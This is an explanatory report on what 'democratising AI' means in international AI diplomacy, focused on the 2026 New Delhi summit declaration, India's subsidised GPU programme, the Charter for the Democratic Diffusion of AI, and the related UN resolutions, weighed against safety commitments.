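# "Democratising AI" in summit diplomacy: what the phrase means and what it does to safety commitments

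## What "democratising AI" means and where governments say it

Governments, companies and international bodies use the phrase "democratising AI" when they promise to spread artificial intelligence more widely. Depending on the speaker, this can mean spreading the use of AI tools, the ability to build them, the profits, the computers and data behind them, or control over the decisions that shape the technology. In February 2026 the phrase appeared in the section headings of the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

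The version of the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. The first section after the preamble is headed "Democratizing AI Resources". The word "safety" does not appear in the document. The closest thing to it is a section on "Secure and Trusted AI". IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, had called the same topic "Safe and Trusted AI" in the concept note for the summit.

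We can't judge whether access has pushed safety off the agenda without knowing what the governments in New Delhi wanted to democratise, because some versions of the idea would loosen control over AI and at least one could tighten it.

### Use, development, profits and governance

Teddy Lee of OpenAI said the phrase "means different things to different people" in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Building the Field of Democratic AI*. Later writers have borrowed their account of those differences from *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Harvard, Google DeepMind and the Collective Intelligence Project. It looks mainly at AI companies, which then had the most influence over who could use and build the technology, and separates four meanings.

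Democratising the *use* of AI means making it easier for a wide range of people to use it, much as 3D printers became cheap and simple in the early 2010s. The goal is to spread the benefits, such as time saved at work and medical advice for people who live far from a doctor or cannot pay for one. Developers also have a reason to want wide use, because a large public will find faults and misuses that internal tests would miss. The methods are lower prices, simpler interfaces, help for organisations adopting AI and, in some regions, internet access.

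When misuse could do severe harm, a developer may prefer restricted access, which means releasing a model or capability only to selected users. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain from using it directly, and someone with bad intentions could use it to find new toxins. Yet everybody can benefit from the medicines without using the tool. Wide benefit therefore does not always require wide access, but much summit language does not distinguish between the two.

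Democratising *development* means helping more people take part in designing and building AI. Its supporters hope this will speed up innovation, open models to outside scrutiny, and produce systems that suit people whom a handful of laboratories would overlook. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, defended the open release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by saying that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese". The methods include running training courses, making tools that require no programming, granting computing time and coordinating volunteers. In the BigScience project, which the French government funded, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.

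Developers can also share models to varying degrees. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and code are public. A company can restrict access more by keeping the weights and letting people query the model online, or by vetting each applicant. Seger and colleagues caution against expecting too much of these middle options. Meta gave out the weights of its LLaMA language model case by case in early 2023, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and about a week later they were circulating on a file-sharing network.

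*Profits* are the third thing people talk of democratising. The aim is to share the value that flows to the organisations that build and control advanced AI, so that it does not all go to what Microsoft's Kevin Scott called "a handful of companies in the West Coast of the United States". Governments could tax AI firms to fund a basic income, firms could give to charity, or developers could pay the writers and artists whose work trained their models. Under a more unusual proposal, the Windfall Clause, a firm would bind itself in advance to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a large share of world economic output, for example 1%. World output exceeds 100 trillion dollars, so a 1% threshold would be more than a trillion dollars of annual profit.

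Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about who may use AI, who may build it, which models a company should release and where the money goes. The goal is for these decisions to reflect the will of the people they affect, and for even those who dislike a decision to accept the process as fair. Methods range from ordinary legislation to citizens' assemblies.

Seger and colleagues argue that giving more people access to AI's use, development and profits can turn out well or badly, and is not good in itself. Its value depends on whether the people who will live with the consequences want it, which they can express through governance. If a fair public process decided to limit who may download a certain model, the limit would be the democratic outcome, and a company that released the model anyway in the name of democratisation would be overriding it. Societies already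 restrict some medicines, nuclear materials and hazardous laboratories in this way. Seger and colleagues would therefore like speakers who only mean "make available to everyone" to say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratisation".

The argument is harder to apply to diplomacy than to companies, because it presupposes a public whose decision counts, and AI models cross borders. Seger and colleagues concede that existing democratic institutions work only inside democratic societies. They suggest assemblies that represent a whole region or the world, but in 2023 there was little precedent for these beyond company pilots such as Meta's. Putting governance first therefore does not settle who should decide when one country wants open-weight models and another fears their misuse. Their narrower point, that access to a technology is different from control over it, does not depend on settling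 that question. The Global Solutions Initiative (2024) took up this point in a policy brief for the G7 countries, warning that without democratic governance greater access "will not necessarily translate into socially beneficial outcomes". A commentary on the New Delhi summit in the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, had a headline to the effect that democratisation must mean power and not just access.

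### Resources, the meaning that diplomats added

The heading in the New Delhi declaration concerns foundational AI resources, meaning the computing power, data, models and skilled people that a country needs to build or adapt AI. It doesn't exactly fit any of the four meanings. India's Press Information Bureau described this part of the summit's programme as "promoting equitable access to foundational AI resources". According to the Deccan Herald, the remit of the working group behind it included exploring access and affordability and promoting AI infrastructure and data as global public goods.

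The fullest definition of "democratising AI" is in *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the office of the Indian government's chief scientific adviser, which presents it as an explanatory document and not as official policy. Jain takes the phrase to mean making computing power, datasets and models available and affordable to a wide set of users, who should not need to own the infrastructure. Through a public portal, the Indian government offers researchers, start-ups and public bodies time on specialised AI processors for under 100 rupees an hour, against international rates that Jain puts at more than 200. He compares this to the United States' National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared computing through a common portal.

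Seger and colleagues class computing power, data storage, good data and fast internet connections as ways to democratise AI development, because they let more people build AI. In the Indian documents, access to these resources is the aim itself. The intended beneficiaries also change, from the individual builders Mostaque spoke of to "all countries" in the New Delhi text. This aim also leaves open what the resources will be used for. A ministry could use the same subsidised processors to train a model in a national language, which is development, or to run a foreign chatbot for farmers, which is use.

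People also disagree about how access to AI resources affects risk. Seger and colleagues point out that limits on computing power can keep malicious actors from building or modifying large models, and they want the risks and benefits weighed before anyone hands out a great deal of it. By contrast, Jain reports that the committee behind India's AI governance guidelines considers access to foundational resources critical for *mitigating* the risks of AI. These positions are partly compatible, since testing a dangerous model takes much less computing power than training one.

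Capacity building and the access agenda also belong with this meaning. Capacity building is the training, funding, infrastructure and institutional help that let a country develop, use or regulate AI itself, so it is broader than resources and can include the means to supervise AI. The access agenda is the policy aim of making AI tools and the resources behind them available and affordable to more countries and people. It covers use, development and resources, but does not by itself include a share of the profits or a say in decisions.

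Governments have not always described access to AI in terms of democracy. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists protecting democratic values, the rule of law and a free press as one of the participants' undertakings, and closing digital divides in "access, skills, benefits" as another. By 2026 governments were using the language of democracy to describe access, but it had lost some of its meaning. The endorsers of the New Delhi text include China and Cuba, both one-party states, which can hardly have understood "democratizing" as a reference to competitive elections.

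### How researchers use the word

Researchers also use the term loosely. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, examined how it appears in papers on natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language) and machine learning (ML). They searched the main archive of language-technology papers and three leading machine-learning conferences, up to November 2023, for sentences containing the string "democra". They removed irrelevant hits, such as the names of organisations, first with a word list and then by hand, which left 916 excerpts from 506 papers.

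Two of the researchers labelled each excerpt by theme. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.97 for themes stated outright in a paper and 0.89 for themes they had to infer, but only 0.35 for the finer labels, which covered 110 concepts. Subramonian and colleagues defend the low figure on the ground that chance agreement is unlikely with so many labels, but kappa already allows for chance, so the results on concepts deserve less confidence than those on themes.

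Democratisation was by far the most common theme, with 213 papers. Another 67 dealt with things that democracy needs or benefits from, and 58 with dangers to it. One researcher then recorded, for each of the 213, what was to be democratised, what was supposed to bring this about and what the goal was. Of these papers, 59% gave no cause and 75% gave no goal. The causes given were mostly savings in computing, time or money, and the usual goals were wider access and use without expertise. Papers that discussed democracy in other contexts tended to associate it with debate, deliberation and decision-making, which the papers on democratisation rarely mentioned.

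The two percentages come from one annotator's reading of sentences that contain the word itself, so authors who explained their purpose a paragraph later would count as having stated none. As a check, Subramonian and colleagues read 30 of the papers in full and report that none considered what exactly was being democratised or contained a plan for doing it. This makes the pattern believable even if the exact figures are imprecise. The study is about researchers and applies to diplomats only by analogy, but its three criteria (a target, a cause and a goal) are also a good test for a summit declaration.

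### Sorting the New Delhi text

In the central sentence under "Democratizing AI Resources", the governments recognise the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". The target is resources, and the goal is partly development and partly use ("adopt and deploy"). The drafters were clearer about both the target and the goal than most of the researchers in the 2024 study. The section is weakest on the cause, since its only instrument is a voluntary charter.

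A second phrase comes from the section on social empowerment, which describes AI's promise as "enabling individuals to access knowledge, cross-border AI solutions, information, services, opportunities". This covers only using AI services, not building them or making decisions about them.

The preamble is harder to classify. In it, the governments declare that the promise of AI depends on its benefits being "shared by humanity". "Benefits" most naturally means the benefits of using AI rather than profits, because Seger and colleagues define profits as the value that goes to the organisations that build and control AI, and the declaration contains no tax, windfall pledge or payment to the people whose work trained the models.

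The text therefore leaves out profits and barely covers governance. It refers twice to "multistakeholder" cooperation, which means involving companies, researchers and civic groups along with governments, but the governments don't offer those groups or the public any decision about AI. Producing a text that ninety countries support may have spread influence among those countries, but it gives their citizens no new say.

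### What an endorsement commits a government to

A summit declaration is a joint statement of views. Unlike a treaty, it creates no legal duties and parliaments do not ratify it. A government endorses it by agreeing to be listed under the text, sometimes after the summit. Fortune (2026) reported 88 endorsers, including the United States and China, when the New Delhi declaration came out, and the Indian ministry's list now has 92. "Voluntary and non-binding" means that no one has to take part and no one can enforce anything. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short New Delhi text.

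To "recognize the importance of" something is to agree that it matters, without promising to do anything about it. To "take note of" a document is weaker still, since in United Nations usage the phrase implies neither approval nor disapproval. The New Delhi governments "take note of" things six times, including the charter on spreading AI resources. They describe themselves as "committed" once, to "advancing our shared aspirations".

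The governments noted that the charter exists and added that it binds nobody. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, overstates this when it describes the charter as a "collective commitment" and as "adopted in the summit's final declaration".

A safety commitment is a stated promise by a government or developer to test for, limit or report severe risks from AI. It is defined by its content and can be as voluntary as anything from New Delhi. The newest example arose outside the summits, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France convened on 9 November 2026. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports Macron's statement afterwards that all the participants had made commitments on three priorities: independent public assessment of the risks of the most advanced models, the sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and holding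 developers accountable. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the resulting Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text is too weak to be effective. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents safety and access as compatible, giving the signatories' aim as AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

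Companies also made promises in New Delhi, called the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The participants included makers of frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* describes the first commitment as generating evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. That evidence is useful to a labour ministry, but this is not a safety commitment because it obliges no one to look for severe risks or to report them.

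Oversight is the power of a regulator, institute or independent evaluator to examine AI systems and have problems corrected. It differs from a safety commitment, which a developer can make and keep even if no one else is able to check.

### The summit series

New Delhi was the fourth in a series of intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England. The fifth is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host another in 2028.

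| Summit | Date | Host | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI safety |
| Seoul | May 2024 | South Korea | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris | February 2025 | France | AI action |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | AI impact ("People, Planet, and Progress") |
| Geneva | June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

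Observers with quite different sympathies describe the drift in the last column in similar terms. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, saw in New Delhi a shift away from "AI safety" as the organising frame and towards diffusion, adoption and development. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, credit the summit with prioritising questions that the "earlier, safety-oriented iterations" had not, such as who controls the resources AI depends on.

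The displacement claim, that the access agenda has replaced safety commitments in international AI diplomacy, is stronger than either of these observations. A list of themes cannot establish it, since governments can keep their earlier promises after renaming a summit, or let them lapse while still using the word "safety".

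## The case for putting access and resources first: India and the New Delhi summit

The Indian government's case for the access agenda starts from the fact that a few firms in a few countries hold most of the foundational AI resources. An issue note attached to the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources* (2025) says this uneven concentration "increases the risk of marginalizing many countries", particularly in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

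Many of those countries pay to use foreign systems. Charukeshi Bhatt, writing in the Carnegie India collection by Singh and colleagues, explains why these can be a poor substitute. A model trained on little text in a language can still answer fluently in it, but with meanings and assumptions borrowed from other languages. A farmer who asks about a local crop or a land law may get a confident wrong answer and have no way of checking it. Adding more text doesn't always help, because much of the available digital text comes from laws and government documents. Bhatt cites research in Africa in which native speakers found such language alien to the way they talk.

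Supporters also worry about power. Saurabh Garg, the senior Indian official who chaired the summit's working group on AI resources, said most countries want "agency in AI" as well as access to it, at a New Delhi session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Deepali Khanna of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, told the same audience that the divide in computing power "will determine who shapes the future of AI". A government with no staff who can train or analyse a model will struggle to contribute to negotiations over rules for models.

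Indian officials count market concentration among the dangers of AI. The summary of national policy in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) lists "systemic risks linked to market concentration and geopolitical instability" alongside cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. That helps explain why the committee behind the guidelines treats access to resources as a way to reduce risk. Other things being equal, though, the guidelines give "responsible innovation" priority over "cautionary restraint". Similarly, in Singh and colleagues' view, the summit established that development goals are not "secondary concerns to be addressed after the questions of safety".

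Prime Minister Narendra Modi was still arguing for wider access in October 2026, when he told board members of the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, that affordable digital services must reach the Global South. He also asked them for solutions to cyber fraud and ways to identify AI-generated content, according to Rediff's *Modi Calls For Democratisation Of Technology For Global South* (2026).

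### How uneven the distribution is

India generates nearly 20% of the world's data and has about 3% of its data-centre capacity, according to Singh and colleagues. The comparison is popular with Indian officials, but it is loose because ordinary data centres mostly store files and run websites, and a country's share of the world's data largely reflects how many of its people are online.

The gap is clearer in funding. The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees, or roughly 1.1 billion dollars. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) compares this with the 195 to 205 billion dollars that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to invest in 2026. At that rate, Alphabet would spend the Indian programme's five-year budget about every two days. India's AI start-ups raised 1.3 billion dollars last year, 0.6% of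 the world's private equity and venture funds.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the summit that smaller, specialised models can serve more than 90% of uses, according to BestMediaInfo's *Vaishnaw outlines India's five-layer AI stack*. If he is right, a country can get most of what it wants from AI without competing at the frontier, and the resources it lacks cost much less than Alphabet's budget suggests.

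The figures for Africa support the same conclusion. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technologist, told the New Delhi session that people constantly ask for more GPUs (graphics processing units, the specialised chips that train and run AI models) without saying how many. Her team therefore built an index of demand, which puts Africa's need for training and research at 2.5 million GPU hours a year (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). Africa has about 125,000, or 5% of that.

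The 95% shortfall is small in absolute terms, since about 285 GPUs running constantly for a year would provide the full 2.5 million hours. Gitau mentioned that one company, Cassava, is installing 2,000 GPUs on the continent and asked how many hours those would provide. Running constantly, they would provide about 17.5 million a year, seven times the stated need. Paying customers would take many of those hours, and Gitau's figure covers only what Africa needs "to start computing well". Still, a single donor could fix a shortage of this size, so it is fair to ask what the summit did about it.

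### The working group and its model

The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* records that India chaired all seven of the summit's working groups alongside international co-chairs. Egypt and Kenya co-chaired the group on democratising AI resources. In *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, a Carnegie India podcast interview, Singh and Garg (2026) say that more than 30 countries and several international organisations took part. They describe the group's method as bottom-up, with an agenda drawn from consultations, bilateral talks and contacts outside official channels rather than from the positions of the leading AI countries. The recurring complaints were too little computing power, too little good data, and dependence on foreign platforms.

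The group had limited time for this. It first met on 6 November 2025, in a 90-minute video call with 55 minutes for open discussion. Members had a week to send written comments, and the summit opened fifteen weeks after the call. Indian officials had already written the issue note and its three guiding questions: how countries could widen access, how they could pool infrastructure, and what development institutions, technology companies and rich countries could contribute. None of the questions covered whether wider access might bring risks. This may simply reflect a division of labour, since another working group was responsible for safety and trust, but it meant that the people designing the access agenda had no instruction to consider access and safety together.

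Garg drew the group's solution from India's digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems that public and private services run on. The two best-known examples are Aadhaar, which gives each resident an identity number linked to fingerprints and iris scans, and UPI (the Unified Payments Interface), which lets people send money instantly between accounts at different banks from almost any payment app. Companies and ministries build their services on these systems instead of each constructing their own. The issue note proposes that computing power, datasets and models become "shared global Public Goods" in the same way.

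*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that India's national supercomputers could anchor a first hub, which would give partner countries computing credits, host multilingual models and train government teams.

The comparison with UPI fits datasets and models better than it fits computing power. A thousand more people can use a dataset or a model, like a payment standard, without leaving less for the first user. But an hour of computing power that one laboratory uses is unavailable to everyone else, and the chips need replacing after some years, so somebody has to keep paying for it and decide who gets it. When the moderator of the New Delhi session asked Garg whether India would ration access, he replied that the focus was "not on rationing but on intelligent prioritization". The difference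 is hard to see once demand exceeds supply, although in India supply has so far exceeded demand.

### The Charter, MAITRI and the Global AI Impact Commons

The working group's main text is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. It has three stated aims: wider access to foundational AI resources, more innovation that suits local needs, and AI ecosystems that can withstand shocks. Neither these aims nor the declaration includes a share of the profits or a public say in decisions. Governments are to pursue the aims "while respecting national laws", which leaves existing restrictions in place, including any export controls on advanced chips.

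IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists the Charter separately from the summit declaration. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations that endorsed the Charter, but don't name them. The declaration's 92 endorsers, listed by India's Ministry of External Affairs, only "take note" of the Charter. So roughly a quarter as many endorsed the Charter, which is wholly about access, even though it is non-binding. Commentators who cite the 92 as proof of a world consensus on democratising AI are counting support for a much weaker statement.

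MAITRI is the group's proposal for putting the Charter into practice. The name means "friendship" in Hindi and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Business Standard's *Mospi secy seeks federated global AI infra with citizens as co-creators* (2026) describes a common platform to which countries, companies and philanthropies would contribute computing power, datasets, models and skilled people. Other countries could use or adapt whatever suited them. Garg built the plan around six headings: compute, capability, collaboration, connectivity, compliance and context. He expects it to begin as a free set of digital tools and grow into a global platform "owned by all".

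In February 2026 MAITRI was still only a proposal. Neither the declaration nor IndiaAI's list of twelve outcome documents mentions it. In May, Singh and Garg called it one of the working group's two key results, but Garg said the real work was only beginning, and the published summary of the interview names no contributor and no amount of computing power. In October India joined nine other pilot countries in the AI for Good Lab, a project of the United Nations telecoms agency, the International Telecommunication Union. Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) lists India's contribution as its "model of shared compute", along with open datasets and digital public infrastructure, which amounts to sharing know-how rather than processors.

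The Global AI Impact Commons came from a different working group, on economic growth and social good, and is further along. It is an online collection of AI projects that have delivered measurable results. Each project is described in the same format, covering its outcomes, partners, costs and staffing, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. According to the entry, the project needs modest resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition. African courts are now piloting it.

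Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh, who assess the Commons in the Carnegie India collection, want it to include failures as well as successes. That would make it much more useful, because a ministry deciding what to buy needs to know which projects collapsed and why. They also warn that the Commons could become "an unreliable archive" without steady funding, a permanent home and constant updating, all of which they still described as future needs in April 2026. Carnegie India helped to create the Commons, so these reservations come from people who want it to succeed. The summit also produced a Trusted AI Commons, a separate collection of technical tools and benchmarks.

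### Voluntary and unfunded

The Charter, MAITRI and the Global AI Impact Commons are voluntary and no government has put money behind them, which is the obvious objection to this approach. But a year earlier in Paris, backers put 400 million dollars into Current AI, an initiative for AI in the public interest, as Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) notes. By the time of the New Delhi summit, Current AI was about to launch its first product, an open hardware device that addresses linguistic diversity.

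Supporters can reply that the voluntary wording attracted wide participation. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, even though the American delegation said it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for governing AI globally. A binding Charter would almost certainly have lost the United States, whose companies hold much of what the other countries want. The safety promises that companies made in Seoul were also voluntary, so anyone who dismisses the Charter for being voluntary has to dismiss those promises too.

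This explains the lack of legal force but not the lack of money, because a voluntary pledge can still specify an amount. Gitau told the session that the United Nations Development Programme's office in Italy had said it could donate 1.5 million GPU hours, out of the 2.5 million she estimates Africa needs in a year. India was then advertising a public pool of 38,000 GPUs, which could supply all 2.5 million hours in under three days. At the average price that Indian suppliers bid, those hours would cost about 290 million rupees, or 0.3% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

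Sharing across borders has practical limits. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance pointed out that signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds, and that many countries require companies to process data domestically. The delay can spoil a live service, but it matters little to a researcher whose training run lasts for days. Data laws are a more serious obstacle for health or tax records than for a collection of public-domain texts in Swahili. Seow suggested that countries and charities pool their demand and bargain with cloud companies for lower prices, which would also need somebody to commit to buying.

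The summit produced some cooperation. India, Italy and Kenya announced a partnership to develop voice-operated AI services in Africa. *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026), from Kenya's Ministry of ICT, presents the partnership as part of an effort to create "100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030". But the strongest reply to the charge of empty words is that India was already spending its own money at home on the policy it recommended to others.

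### India's computing programme

The government does not own most of the chips in its public pool. Private companies bid to supply GPU time, and the lowest bid sets the price for each type of chip. The government then pays up to 40% of the cost for users of its portal. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the average winning bid at about 115 rupees an hour after three rounds of bidding. Official statements say users pay 65 rupees, less than a dollar.

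Supply has grown quickly. The first round of bidding brought in 18,693 GPUs, the pool passed 38,000 by December 2025, and the latest published count, for June 2026, is more than 45,000. A further round for 10,000 is under way. The pool is still far short of the 100,000 that the government promised by the end of 2026. The 20,000 that Vaishnaw announced at the summit, added to the 38,000, would not have reached that target either.

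The programme has also produced things people can use. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and chosen 20 proposals for Indian-built models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). It also counted 62 prototypes and 20 AI tools in service. Its public library grew from about 9,500 datasets in February to more than 14,000 in July. In November the government unveiled three models. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters, handles Indian and international languages, and can run without an internet connection.

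Demand for the processors has been disappointing. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October. The 237 projects had received about 9.3 million GPU hours by the end of July, which the June pool of 45,000 GPUs could deliver in less than nine days. This total may understate use, because it may leave out time that the government granted separately to the makers of large models. But Financial Express cites an estimate by Rhodium Group, an American research firm, that nearly 80% of the GPUs sit unused despite the low prices.

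Rhodium's explanation is that few Indian companies need to train models. The large IT firms prefer global cloud services, most start-ups build applications on existing models, and Indians mainly use foreign AI products that run on foreign companies' clouds. Yet Indian universities complain of a shortage. In Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand*, Ram Kumar Kakani, vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, says academia has received a "very small" share of the subsidised computing. Universities want GPU time they can count on for the length of a research project, and Kakani proposes attaching a fixed number of GPU hours to every research grant.

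Chips can sit idle while researchers remain frustrated, because a low hourly price removes only one of the barriers to access. When Gitau worked on digital projects for the African Development Bank, her team would buy computers for a country, return three years later and find that nobody had ever switched them on. She now advises African governments to prepare their staff, datasets and uses before buying hardware. Nigeria comes top of her index of demand but does much worse on her measure of readiness, which includes electricity supply and trained people. Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI, fears that the push for computing power will leave countries with "white elephants", data centres that run far below capacity. India's experience so far makes this fear reasonable, especially since India has more engineers and a bigger software industry than nearly any country MAITRI is meant to help.

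Spending has been slow as well. The government spent 193 million rupees on the mission in its first financial year, cut the second year's budget from 20 billion to 8 billion, and allotted 10 billion for the third. Even if it spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of the mission's total budget after three of its five years.

In response, the ministry plans to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, so that they stay profitable until Indian demand picks up. In the current bidding round, it has also promised to buy five years of GPU time in advance and hand it out as people apply. The advance purchase moves the risk of idle machines from the companies to the taxpayer. At the earlier average price, five years of continuous time on 10,000 GPUs would cost about 50 billion rupees, more than the mission's entire computing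 budget of 45.6 billion, though lower bids or contracts for fewer hours would reduce the cost.

The mission's budget for "Safe & Trusted AI" is 205 million rupees, 0.2% of the total, against 44% for computing power. That is a very small sum, even considering that safety research needs far less hardware than a national computing pool and that other agencies also deal with AI risks. The cabinet approved these amounts in March 2024, almost two years before the New Delhi summit, so India's preference for resources over safety work was domestic policy before it became part of its summit diplomacy.

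### Dependence by another route

Companies announced more than 200 billion dollars of AI investment in India at the summit, by Singh and colleagues' count, while the trade publication EnterpriseAM gives 250 billion for infrastructure alone. Among the American companies, Google pledged 15 billion for a centre in Visakhapatnam, and OpenAI agreed to work with Tata Consultancy Services on a large data centre. Critics object that a country doesn't become more independent by hosting machines that foreign companies own. Vilas Dhar, head of the American charity the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, had met Modi and several technology executives the day before he spoke in New Delhi. He said that when he asked who would benefit from the new data centres, the conversation sometimes fell flat. The idea that computing power in a few hands will eventually help everyone reminded him of "trickle-down economics".

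Data centres also burden the country that hosts them. Adarsh Ranjan, in the Carnegie India collection, points out that most Indian data centres are in cities already short of water, and that developers can build them without a comprehensive environmental assessment. The government has meanwhile offered cloud companies a long tax holiday if they use Indian facilities.

Two Indian companies account for nearly all of the lower total. Reliance Industries promised 110 billion dollars over seven years, and Adani Enterprises promised 100 billion by 2035. But who uses the data centres may matter more than who owns them. By Rhodium's figures, the global cloud giants lease roughly 60% of India's data-centre capacity, and facilities that serve only Indian organisations make up less than 13%. The chips also come from abroad, as Jitin Prasada, a junior technology minister, told parliament in August.

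Garg proposes a federated system instead of a central store. Data stay with whoever produced them, and shared technical standards let others use them safely. This would stop any platform, foreign or Indian, from collecting everyone's data in the name of sharing, but it would not change who makes the chips.

The government points to its progress in building its own hardware. Financial Express' *How India is building a supercomputer network to beat foreign supply bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Indian supercomputers now contain 6,000 domestically designed servers, which a home-grown network can link. The servers reduce India's reliance on foreign equipment makers, but the country still imports the most advanced AI chips. An Indian company developed two of the three "indigenous" models from November, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, and trained them on Google's cloud processors.

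A dispute in November 2026 showed how differently people understand independence. Sarvam, one of the first start-ups that the mission chose to build an Indian model, began selling access to Chinese models such as DeepSeek through its own service. Critics thought this improper for a company with state support. S. Krishnan, the technology ministry's top civil servant, replied that it broke no rule, since Sarvam was running open-weight models from India and needed revenue while it developed its own models (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). His defence is sound on continuity of service, because the Chinese developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on Sarvam's machines, but Sarvam's customers would still depend on that developer for the next version.

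Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India doubts that full self-sufficiency is the right goal. He says the government's 2025 white paper on AI infrastructure covers sharing computing power within India but not India's position among the countries competing for it. He wants India to find a stage of the supply chain where other countries would come to depend on it, such as packaging and testing the general-purpose processors that data centres use alongside GPUs, and to use that dependence as leverage. He also wants India to move soon, because the terms on offer may get worse as frontier AI grows. This is a more believable route to influence than 100,000 rented GPUs, but it relies on a domestic market of 1.4 billion people and $10 billion of committed investment in semiconductors. Most countries in the Global South have nothing comparable to bargain with, so a shared platform like MAITRI, which is still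 a proposal, matters more to them than to India.

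## Capacity building at the United Nations and in Chinese and American offers

Countries without India's market or engineers can also turn to the United Nations, China or the United States. All three offer poorer countries help with AI, which they call access, but they are not equally able to provide it. According to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in Geneva in July 2026 that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. The UN has no comparable computing power and depends on what others give.

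### Two resolutions in the same language

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI between March and July 2024. Like most Assembly resolutions, they are non-binding recommendations.

The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that more than 120 other governments co-sponsored or backed it. China led the drafting of resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July with over 140 co-sponsors, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 governments must have supported both. In both resolutions, the Assembly "resolves to bridge" the AI divide between countries.

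The American-led and Chinese-led UN resolutions call for much the same things on capacity building. The American-led text, the General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), calls on governments to help developing countries gain technical expertise, use data and computing power, write their own regulations and get better at buying AI systems. The Assembly also wants money and technology transfer mobilised "urgently", but the transfer is to be "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of the technology can refuse.

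The same phrase appears in the Chinese-led text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It gives more detail on methods, such as joint research laboratories, capacity-building centres, training courses and workshops. Neither resolution specifies a sum of money.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, presented the Chinese draft as a response to most people's lack of real access to AI so far, especially in developing countries. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) also highlighted the draft's call for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. That call is probably a complaint about American export controls on advanced chips, although the American-led resolution contains almost the same words about business. The Chinese text differs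 by giving those words their own paragraph, addressed to the whole international community.

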